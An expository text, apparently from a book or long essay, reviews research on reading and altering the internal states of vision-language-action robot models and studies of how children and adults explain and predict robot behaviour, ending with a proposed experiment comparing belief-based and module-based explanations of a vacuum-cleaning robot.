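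The experiment shows that someone can have complete data about a machine with well-defined modules and still not find them. Not finding modules is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Damage that stops one behaviour is also weak evidence that the damaged part has the job of producing it. We can't conclude that the same methods fail on brains, because brains differ from chips in important ways, such as usually surviving the loss of one cell.

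### Reading a robot's network

The control systems of many recent robots pose the same problem on a much larger scale. An *end-to-end policy* is one trained network that maps sensor input to motor commands without designed modules. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Some VLAs are single networks and others have two designed parts, but in both, training determines what the numbers inside them represent.

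OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters and outputs seven numbers at each step, which specify how the arm should move and turn and what the gripper should do. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, examined its internal activity with linear probes, like those researchers used on the Othello network. They recorded 50 successful runs of ten simulated tasks, in which the arm always picked up a black bowl and put it on a plate. For each of the 33 layers of activity, they trained one probe to read *object states*, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and another to read *action states*, such as whether the arm has grasped the bowl or should move towards the plate.

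Most layers gave accuracies above 90 per cent. The team had expected object states to show up in earlier layers and action states in later ones, which would have resembled a division into perception and planning. They found no such order, and suggested that their data were too uniform to reveal one, since only the two bowls changed places and the target was always the plate.

The accuracies are also less impressive than they sound. Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, but didn't otherwise balance the data. If a statement is true in 3 per cent of frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is 97 per cent accurate.

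The team sent the probes' outputs to a separate program that stored them as its "beliefs" about the scene. An engineer could use these to monitor the robot, but the experiment didn't test whether OpenVLA itself uses the same information to move the arm.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tried to predict from OpenVLA's internal activity how the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Probes on the network's later activity predicted the change better than probes on its initial encoding of the scene, and the team concluded that OpenVLA contains a model of the world. A simpler explanation may be that the later activity also carries information about what the arm is about to do, which partly predicts how the scene will change.

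### Readable but not used

An internal state is a representation, in the sense used so far, only if the system uses it because of what it stands for. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that are easy to run together when researchers say that a network represents something:

- **Weak decodability:** a probe can read the quantity in situations like those it learned from.
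- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still gives the right answer when someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on, such as the instruction.
- **Steerability:** altering the state so that the probe reads a new value makes the robot act as if the value really were different.

They studied π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and tried to read what fraction of a task remained. A simple probe accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. But when they changed the instruction from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, and kept the images the same, its estimate hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned to estimate progress from the scene alone. A second probe, trained on swapped instructions as well, responded to the change but tracked ordinary progress much less accurately.

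They then altered the network's state to represent the robot as 20 percentage points further through its task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements didn't become more like those it makes later in the task.

An example with invented numbers shows how a quantity can be readable and yet have no effect. Suppose a layer's state is just two numbers, (1, 0.5), and the probe calculates the fraction remaining as

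0.3 × first + 0.4 × second = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

To make the probe read 0.3, we shift the state along the probe's direction to (0.76, 0.18), which gives 0.228 + 0.072 = 0.3. But suppose the next layer uses only 4 × first − 3 × second. This value was 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 before the shift and is 3.04 − 0.54 = 2.5 after it. The probe's reading now indicates that the robot has made progress, but the robot moves exactly as it would have without the shift.

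Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one direction in the first layer, and the next layer might use some other combination of the numbers that also tracks progress. They did find that engineers can use the probe as an alarm, even if the robot doesn't use the signal itself, because the probe's reading tends to stall when the robot gets into unfamiliar situations.

### The wrong sauce

A similar gap appears in what robots pick up. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenes of six objects each. In training, each scene had always been paired with the same target, such as the tomato sauce. They kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as the barbecue sauce. Depending on the model, the arm went for the old target in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Two of the models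 did almost as badly on real arms.

Jiang and colleagues asked where the error arose in two of their models, just as John could ask whether his smart speaker had misheard him or searched badly. Probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the part of the network that processes the instruction, so the name of the barbecue sauce was still present there. This is not very surprising, because the instruction contains the name. The models also didn't ignore language completely. On a set of tasks where the scene doesn't reveal what to do, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98 to about 12 per cent.

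So the fault seems to arise somewhere between the name and the choice of object. The team found that the instruction contributed less to the movements than the images or the robot's own position did, and that training on these scenes had made the network's states depend more on the scene. They don't claim to have shown that either causes the error.

### Changing the network's states

Other researchers have altered the internal states and watched the robot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked, as they would in a language model, for units that favour words such as "slow" or "up", and held those units at a fixed level. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved on average about 28 per cent further per step when they fixed the "fast" units than when they fixed the "slow" ones.

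With a related model on a real arm, the "low" units produced the lowest movements of a toy penguin, and the "slow" units produced the slowest commands. The "high" and "fast" units changed little, perhaps because the arm was already moving high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered model's commands, and the researchers compared the commands each altered version would have sent. Changing states related to "slow" still affected the output more than changing randomly chosen ones, which is better evidence than any accuracy score that the model uses those states.

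Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran a more drastic experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a model's states during one task and wrote them over its states during another. With π0.5 in simulation, the arm's movements then resembled those from the recorded task more than those from the current one 99.6 per cent of the time. The effect was much weaker in two of the other four models, at 52 and 57 per cent. These figures exclude near-ties, which were rare for π0.5 but made up 60 per cent of the steps for one model.

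The researchers repeated the test on a real arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they wrote in states recorded during the stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs, although it had been told to move the toy. When they wrote in states from the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, although it had been told to stack the blocks. Without the recorded states, the arm never did the wrong task, and with random changes of the same size it did so once in 48 runs.

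Next they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. With the unaltered model, the arm went to the object's new position.

The recorded states could be about the toy or about a place on the table, just as the frog's state might be about flies or about small dark things. Moving the toy lets us distinguish the two possibilities. Grant and colleagues conclude from this result that the states are tied to places, and that this explains why such robots often fail when someone shifts an object slightly.

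The first conclusion seems right for the states they copied, but those came from two late layers of the part that generates movements. If an engineer recorded the vacuum cleaner's wheel speeds and replayed them the next day, the robot would also drive to where the station was yesterday, but that wouldn't show it has no map entry for the station. The unaltered model found the toy after the move, so some earlier stage must have supplied the toy's new position.

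Their other results fit a division of labour. In three of the models, one part processes images and language and another generates movements. In the model they studied most closely, overwriting the movement part's states sent the arm to the wrong places, whereas overwriting the image-and-language part's states mostly made the arm stall. In four of the five models, after removing the instruction, they could restore the right goal by editing only the states involved in processing the instruction. Edits taken from the wrong task did not restore it.

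Some of their lesions are much less informative. In one model, switching off any single layer reduced success to zero. Like the transistors whose loss stopped every game, those layers are necessary, but we still don't know what any of them does.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, use a gentler method, *activation patching*. They run a model once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, copy the state of one layer from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the error disappears. They studied π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction or one with "left" instead of "right", but much less to synonyms or the names of absent objects.

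The instruction's influence was concentrated in different layers in the two models. In GR00T N1.7, these were mostly the early layers through which the movement part receives its information. The researchers cautiously suggest that this may reflect the model's design. Their method locates where words affect the movements, but it doesn't test whether the model interprets the words correctly.

### A message nobody can read

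π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both have a large network that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller one that generates movements. As Wulff and Cangelosi explain, the smaller network gets its information about the scene and the task only through the states of the larger one. *Dual-system* designs go further and run a slow network for understanding the task alongside a fast one for moving. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, the two typically communicate through learned vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

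A diagram of such a robot looks like the vacuum cleaner's, with two boxes joined by an arrow, but what passes between the boxes is harder to interpret. The vacuum cleaner's localiser sends the planner two numbers, and its programmer can tell us that they are metres east and north. Each state vector in OpenVLA has 4,096 numbers without units or labels, and vectors in other designs are similarly opaque. Training adjusted the sender and the receiver until the robot moved correctly, without requiring the messages between them to make sense to people.

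In *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), a dual-system model, the slow part sends the fast part a vector that guides it for several time steps, until the next one arrives. We can predict some failures without reading the vector. Suppose it is used for eight steps, and someone moves a cup just after the first. For the next seven steps, the fast part has fresh sensor readings but an old vector. It will probably cope if the vector specifies only which object to fetch, but if the vector also specifies where the object is, the arm may start reaching for the wrong place. To help find out what the vector specifies, we could move the cup at different moments or substitute a vector from a scene where the cup is somewhere else.

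Designers could make the slow part send a sentence instead, and some designs do produce descriptions in words. A sentence would be easier to read, but we would still have to check what the fast part does with it. The robots that picked up the wrong sauce had a readable instruction and didn't follow it.

### What exactly fails?

Braitenberg's vehicle and the governor are easy to divide into parts, and we can say what each part does. But they have no representations, or have them only in a very thin sense. The aggressive vehicle doesn't store the lamp's position, but we can still explain why it hits the lamp by describing its sensors, crossed wires and motors.

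π0.5's estimate of its progress is a different failure of representation. The vehicle uses its signals without storing anything, whereas π0.5 contains information about progress that, as far as anyone has shown, it doesn't use. The name of the barbecue sauce is an intermediate case, because the instruction does affect the arm's movements but rarely decides which object it picks up.

The microprocessor has both modules and states that stand for something, since its designers put them there. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find them, but that doesn't mean the chip lacks them. The vector between two networks is probably a similar case. We know which part sends it and which part receives it, and experiments that overwrite such states have begun to show what they do.

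Decomposition fails less often than one might expect. No part of the wall-following robot follows walls, and no part of the shared computer counts to 35, but dividing each system differently explains its behaviour. Decomposition would fail completely only if no division made the system even nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense.

A large vision-language-action (VLA) network might also resist decomposition. Grant and colleagues removed single features that they had linked to concepts such as particular objects or motions. The removals had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tested, which suggests that the network spreads each concept over many features. But a function spread over many features can still be a single function, just as a company's sales department can have staff in different cities. Nobody has yet shown that these networks can't be divided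 by function, and the edits that restored a missing goal are some evidence that they can.

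## How people explain robots, and what helps them predict

Researchers can copy and overwrite the internal states of a robot's network, but a person who meets a robot at home sees only how it moves and perhaps hears something about it from its maker. Several studies have examined how such people explain what a robot does. Most of these studies sort the explanations into mental and mechanical, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone explains robots by modules that process representations.

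### Why did the robot stop?

*Theoretical vocabularies and styles of explanation of robot behaviours in children* (Datteri and Zecca, 2017) describes three 90-minute sessions with a first-year primary class of 23 in Milan. The children watched small wheeled robots, similar to Braitenberg's vehicles, whose behaviour the adults had programmed in advance. The robots steered towards distant obstacles at their sides and away from close ones. When something was close in front of them, they made a series of odd movements. After a certain number of obstacles, they ran at half speed for a while, as if tired.

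The children had to work out why the robots behaved like this. They watched in groups for about ten minutes at a time, then went back to the classroom, where the adults asked them what the robots were doing and why. Sometimes the children proposed an experiment and tried it in the next round.

Datteri and Zecca sorted the answers in two ways. An explanation can use psychological words or not, and it can give a cause ("mechanistic") or a purpose ("teleological"). The children gave all four combinations:

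| | Psychological words | No psychological words |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "It stopped because it was thinking on where to go." | "Because it has two USB keys inside…" |
| Purpose | "Because it wants to visit its friend!" | "It's digging to find the things it has found." |

The study is qualitative and illustrates its categories with excerpts but gives no counts, so we can't tell which kind of answer was most common. Datteri and Zecca acknowledge that the boundary between causes and purposes is doubtful. If wanting to visit a friend is what makes the robot move, the child who gave that answer has named a cause. They provisionally classed the answer as a purpose because the child cited something the robot was trying to achieve.

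None of these four answers is a module explanation. Thinking about where to go is a cause inside the robot, but the whole robot does the thinking. The USB keys are parts, but the child doesn't say that they hold information or pass it on. Another child said that the robot "realises that we are moving, then it decides to wait". This comes closer because it has two stages, and the second depends on what the robot has realised about the children, but the whole robot does both. In a further example, the wheels want the robot to go somewhere, which divides the robot into parts but gives the wheels a desire instead of a job.

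A module explanation of the "tired" robot might be that one part counts the obstacles and another lowers the speed when the count gets high. In the excerpts, children use "think" and "realise" to give causes as well as purposes, but they never describe a robot as parts that exchange information. Some of them may still have had such ideas, since the adults in the excerpts never ask how the robot realised that anyone was moving.

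### What programming changes

In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?* (Levy and Mioduser, 2007), six kindergarten children worked individually with the researchers over five sessions, describing robots and teaching them new behaviour by setting rules. When a robot followed a single rule, most of the children explained its behaviour in technological terms. When the tasks got harder, most switched to psychological terms. With more programming experience, they moved towards technological explanations or a mixture of the two.

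One girl, Naomi, watched a robot on a sheet of white paper that lay on a darker rug. The robot went forward when its light sensor detected a light surface and turned left when it detected a dark one, so it followed the edge of the paper. Naomi said the robot didn't know what the white was and didn't want to see the rug.

Two weeks later, Naomi watched a robot move on a chequerboard and behave differently when it wore a hat. At first she said that it wanted to walk on the black squares. When the interviewer asked separately about the white squares, the black squares and the robot with its hat on, she answered with rules: on white it turns, on black it goes backwards and forwards, and with the hat it goes straight. The interviewer had supplied the conditions, and Naomi only had to fill in the actions. Her new way of explaining may owe as much to the questions as to her experience.

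Her rules aren't a module explanation either, because they connect the colour of the floor with the robot's movements and leave out everything in between. Another child's remark, that the robot "sensed the light", is more relevant here, because a sensor that produces a state about the light would be the first step in a chain of modules. Levy and Mioduser classed the remark as technological, along with talk of motors. Datteri and Zecca object that it doesn't fit Levy and Mioduser's definition, since the child stated no rule.

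The two-way division is common in this research. Kuperman and Mioduser, in *Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior*, also asked whether children saw robots as psychological or engineering entities. A child who thought of a robot as storing and passing on information would be hard to place in either group.

### A slider between two sentences

The best-known questionnaire for adults has the same problem. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, photographed iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in 34 everyday scenes. Each scene has three pictures and a slider between a mentalistic sentence and a mechanistic one. In one scene, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while the opponent looks away. The slider runs from "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his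 opponent's cards" to "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

The 106 Italian participants scored 40.73 on average, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic). The averages for single scenes ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, answers clustered towards the two ends of the slider. Of these participants, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it.

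Marchesi and colleagues tested whether the overall average was higher than 0 and found that it was. This test is easy to pass, because no score can be below 0 and any move towards the mentalistic sentence raises the average. Nine of the 34 scenes averaged above 50, which is better evidence because it shows that people did sometimes prefer the mentalistic sentence.

Eight of those nine scenes have a person in them. Averaging the published scores gives about 50 for the 13 scenes with people and about 35 for the other 21. The team reported no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they based this on an analysis of which answers vary together, which doesn't compare averages. The gap could still come from the wording of the sentences, which differs from scene to scene, rather than from the people in the pictures.

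### Where would a module explanation go?

In another scene, iCub hands a girl the ball she has pointed to. One end of the slider reads "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and the other "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri objects to this use of "tracked", since a robot can't track a hand without representing it. A participant who chooses the second sentence may therefore be attributing a state with content to the robot, but the questionnaire counts the choice as non-mentalistic.

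The objection applies much more to some of the sentences than to others. The alternative to "iCub likes round objects" is "iCub categorises objects by their shape", which describes something a vision module might do. But someone who says that iCub was unbalanced for a moment attributes no content to it.

Suppose Anna thinks that one part of iCub finds the girl's hand in the camera image and sends its position to another part, which turns the head. Ben thinks that the girl is wearing a magnetic ring that pulls the head. Both move the slider all the way to "tracked" and score 0. Anna's explanation is about modules, but the slider has no separate position for that. The middle doesn't fit either, because a score of 50 means that she finds the two sentences equally plausible.

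Ratings that the team collected before the study give the objection some support. Fourteen philosophy graduates scored the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without pictures and with "Agent A" in place of iCub. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale. Marchesi and colleagues then revised 15 pairs, nearly always because of the mechanistic sentence. The ratings are for the earlier wording, and they don't show why the philosophers scored the mechanistic sentences so high, but perhaps some of them had noticed the same thing as Datteri.

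Datteri also points out that the questionnaire tests only half of the intentional stance. Someone who thinks iCub was trying to cheat has attributed a goal to it, but may not expect it to pursue that goal sensibly. He suggests adapting a 1995 experiment with one-year-olds by György Gergely and colleagues. Some infants repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path round an obstacle to reach a goal, while others saw it take the same path when the obstacle wasn't in the way.

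Once the obstacle was gone, the infants who had seen the ball go round it were more surprised by the curved path than by a straight one, although they had seen only the curved path. They seem to have expected the ball to take the sensible route. The experiment tests this through what the infants predict, without asking them to choose between two descriptions.

### Attributing a mind and believing in one

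Even a perfect questionnaire would leave open how seriously people mean their answers. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers had often run together:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people attribute to robots?
- Does attributing mental states help people predict what robots will do?

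Their example is Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks that are stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, though they know that a drawing isn't angry. People may treat robots the same way, describing a robot in mental terms and then denying that it has a mind when a researcher asks. Participants may also hide what they think. Datteri notes that somebody might avoid the mentalistic end of the slider for fear that the experimenter will find them naive.

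On Datteri's account, however, attributing a desire to a robot means believing that the robot has that desire. An owner who says that the vacuum cleaner wants to recharge, without believing it, is only talking as if the robot had desires, not attributing one to it. This is partly a dispute about the word "attribute". Whoever is right, researchers can't infer a person's beliefs about a robot directly from what the person says.

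Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that people predict behaviour better or worse depending on whether they believe the mental states they attribute are real. It seems plausible that this belief makes no difference when people predict what Donald Duck will do, but less plausible that it makes none when they explain a robot by its modules, because they can act on such an explanation. An owner who believes that the vacuum cleaner really stores a map may open the app and correct it, while one who takes "map" as a figure of speech has no reason to look.

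### Explanations in people's own words

Researchers can avoid both the slider and the direct question by letting people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) had people explain actions by robots and by humans. People used the same basic kinds of explanation for both, including reasons that imply beliefs and desires, though not equally often.

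In Bertram Malle's scheme for explanations of human behaviour, someone can give an agent's reason with or without a mental verb. "It turned left because it wanted to reach the light" and "It turned left to reach the light" both give the agent's reason, though only the first has a mental verb. Datteri and Zecca class the second sentence as non-psychological, on the grounds that a machine can have a purpose without having a mind. Researchers using different schemes can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence about whether people attribute minds to robots.

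Thellman and Ziemke report a similarly ambiguous finding by Brian Fiala and colleagues. Given choices such as whether a robot "knew the location of the box" or "identified the location of the box", participants preferred not to attribute mental states. Identifying a location is what a localiser does, so the participants may have been rejecting beliefs in favour of something like a module explanation. Or they may have meant only that the robot drove up to the box. A researcher could find out which by asking participants whether the robot might have identified the wrong location, and what it would then have done.

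Larghi and Datteri have collected children's explanations of robots and distinguished several kinds of folk-cognitivism among them. There seem to be no published figures on how often children or adults explain robots in this way, or on whether those who do predict robots any better. The existing studies can't easily provide these figures, because their categories group module explanations with other kinds. In Datteri and Zecca's scheme, for example, a child who described a chain of modules that process representations would probably be put in the same category as one who said that the robot stopped because it was happy.

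To count folk-cognitivist explanations, researchers would need to record separately whether an answer mentions parts and whether it mentions states that are about something. Follow-up questions such as "How did it find that out?" would produce more detail, but Naomi's interview shows how easily an adult's questions can change the kind of answer a child gives, so it would be safer to count answers given before the follow-up questions separately from those given after.

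### Helping people predict

Explaining a robot's behaviour is different from predicting it, and these explanations may or may not help with prediction. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that the usefulness of the intentional stance towards robots remained "largely unassessed". They recommended the *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In a version for the vacuum cleaner, participants would see someone move the docking station while the robot was in another room, then predict where the robot would go. Those who answered "to the old place" would be using the robot's information instead of their own.

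Robots are harder to predict than people because their senses differ from ours. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with three robots. One detects objects behind walls, another can't see through glass, and the third senses roughly what a human does. They suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and then adjust for the robot. If so, predictions should get worse as a robot's senses become less like ours. Telling people beforehand what a robot can detect might help, but Thellman and Ziemke knew of no study that had tested this.

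In *Improving robot transparency* (2017), Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson showed some observers only a robot, and showed others the robot along with a live display of the plan it was running. They ran the comparison once with a video and once with the robot in the room. Both times, the observers who saw the display understood the robot's behaviour substantially better.

In one condition, better understanding also went with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", although the display didn't raise ratings of the robot's intelligence. So people who learn more about a machine's control system don't necessarily stop describing it in mental terms. The display isn't quite a module explanation, because an observer can see which part of the plan is active without learning what the robot represents. People who correctly describe what a robot is doing may still fail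 to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### One robot, three ways of reporting

*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets researchers compare kinds of explanation while the robot's behaviour stays the same. A simulated wheeled robot drives round a bookshop or a small house, and a language model answers the user's questions about it. The robot stores its information in a belief-desire-intention structure, which the language model can report in terms of beliefs and intentions ("agentive"), goals and functions ("teleological"), or positions and motor commands ("mechanistic").

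When a user sent the robot to the wellness shelf, the robot said in the agentive version that it believed it knew where it was going. In the teleological version, it said that the goal of the movement was to reach the wellness location. In the mechanistic version, it announced a velocity command. Pisaneschi and colleagues present sample dialogues like these but no data from participants, so they haven't yet shown how any of the reports affect people.

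The dialogues also point to a problem that an experiment would have to solve. The velocity command in the mechanistic report contained the numbers −1.56 and −1.59, which are the shelf's coordinates. Read literally, the command meant that the robot would reverse at 1.56 metres per second. A participant who used that report to predict the robot's behaviour would do badly, but only because the report was wrong.

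Another problem is that the reporting style could affect what the robot does as well as what it says, because the language model that chooses the robot's actions also receives the current style as an input. Researchers can prevent this by recording one drive and showing everyone the same video with different reports. The team already plans to use videos with and without explanations.

None of the three styles is a module explanation, though the platform has most of what it needs to produce one. The robot stores each belief with a confidence value and the part of the system it came from. When a user asked the agentive version for its position, it replied that it was 95 per cent confident, "based on my odometry", meaning its measurements of its own movement. In a module explanation, the robot could report that its odometry puts it at a certain position and that its navigation system uses this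 position to plan a path to the shelf.

### Would you carry the robot?

People with different mental models of a robot often expect the same behaviour from it. In the false-belief task, for instance, one person may think the vacuum cleaner still believes the station is in the kitchen, while another thinks its map is out of date. Both expect it to drive to the kitchen, so the task doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a case in which the robot has seen something but doesn't use what it saw.

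Suppose that the vacuum cleaner has a camera, which sends pictures only to the module that steers round obstacles. The planner takes the station's position from the map, and that map entry changes only when the robot docks. All the participants watch a film in which someone moves the station from the kitchen to the hall while the robot is switched off. The robot later drives to the kitchen. Each participant then reads one of three explanations:

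- The belief group reads that the robot wanted to recharge and still believed that the station was in the kitchen.
- The module group reads that the planner used the position on the map, that this entry changes only when the robot docks, and that the camera serves only to avoid obstacles.
- The informed belief group reads the same explanation as the belief group, and also that the robot changes this belief only when it docks and uses what it sees only to avoid bumping into things.

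Participants then take three tests, each starting with the station in the kitchen and a correct map. They earn £2 if the robot ends up on its station, and can either leave it alone or pay £1 to carry it there. If they think the robot has a probability *p* of reaching the station by itself, leaving it alone earns them 2*p* pounds on average, while carrying it earns them £1. They should therefore carry it only if *p* is below 0.5.

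| What happens | What the robot would do | Belief group | Module group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the station to the hall while the robot is off | drive to the kitchen | carries it | carries it |
| Someone moves the station to the hall in front of the camera | drive to the kitchen | leaves it | carries it |
| Someone puts a chair in the robot's path, in front of the camera | go round the chair and dock | leaves it | leaves it |

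The entries for the two groups are predictions. In the middle row, the belief group should reason that the robot saw the station move and now knows where it is, while the module group should reason that the pictures never reach the map. The chair is included to identify participants who carry the robot every time because they have decided it is blind or stupid.

With only these two groups, a defender of folk psychology could fairly object that the module group had more information. The informed belief group has the same information, expressed in terms of beliefs. If its members carry the robot as often as the module group does, the information made the difference and the vocabulary doesn't matter much. If more of them leave the robot alone, they have probably assumed that it would conclude what a sensible agent would after watching someone move the station. With 100 people in each group,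 a result of 70 against 50 would be a difference of about three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Participants should explain the robot's behaviour in their own words only after the tests, so that the question doesn't influence their choices. Their answers would help to show whether they had adopted the explanation they read. Datteri criticises some earlier experiments in which researchers told participants that a human or a program was controlling a robot's face, and then assumed that this had changed how the participants thought about it. The answers may also mislead, because someone in the module group might carry the robot every time it was necessary and still say that it "thought" the station was in the kitchen.

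These tests favour the module group because they depend on a peculiarity of the robot's design. A fair comparison would also include ordinary errands, such as cleaning one of ten rooms or staying out of another, and give people only a few seconds to predict where the robot will go. The belief group might well do better on these, since they can answer from what the robot has been told to do and where it believes the rooms are, without working through its modules.
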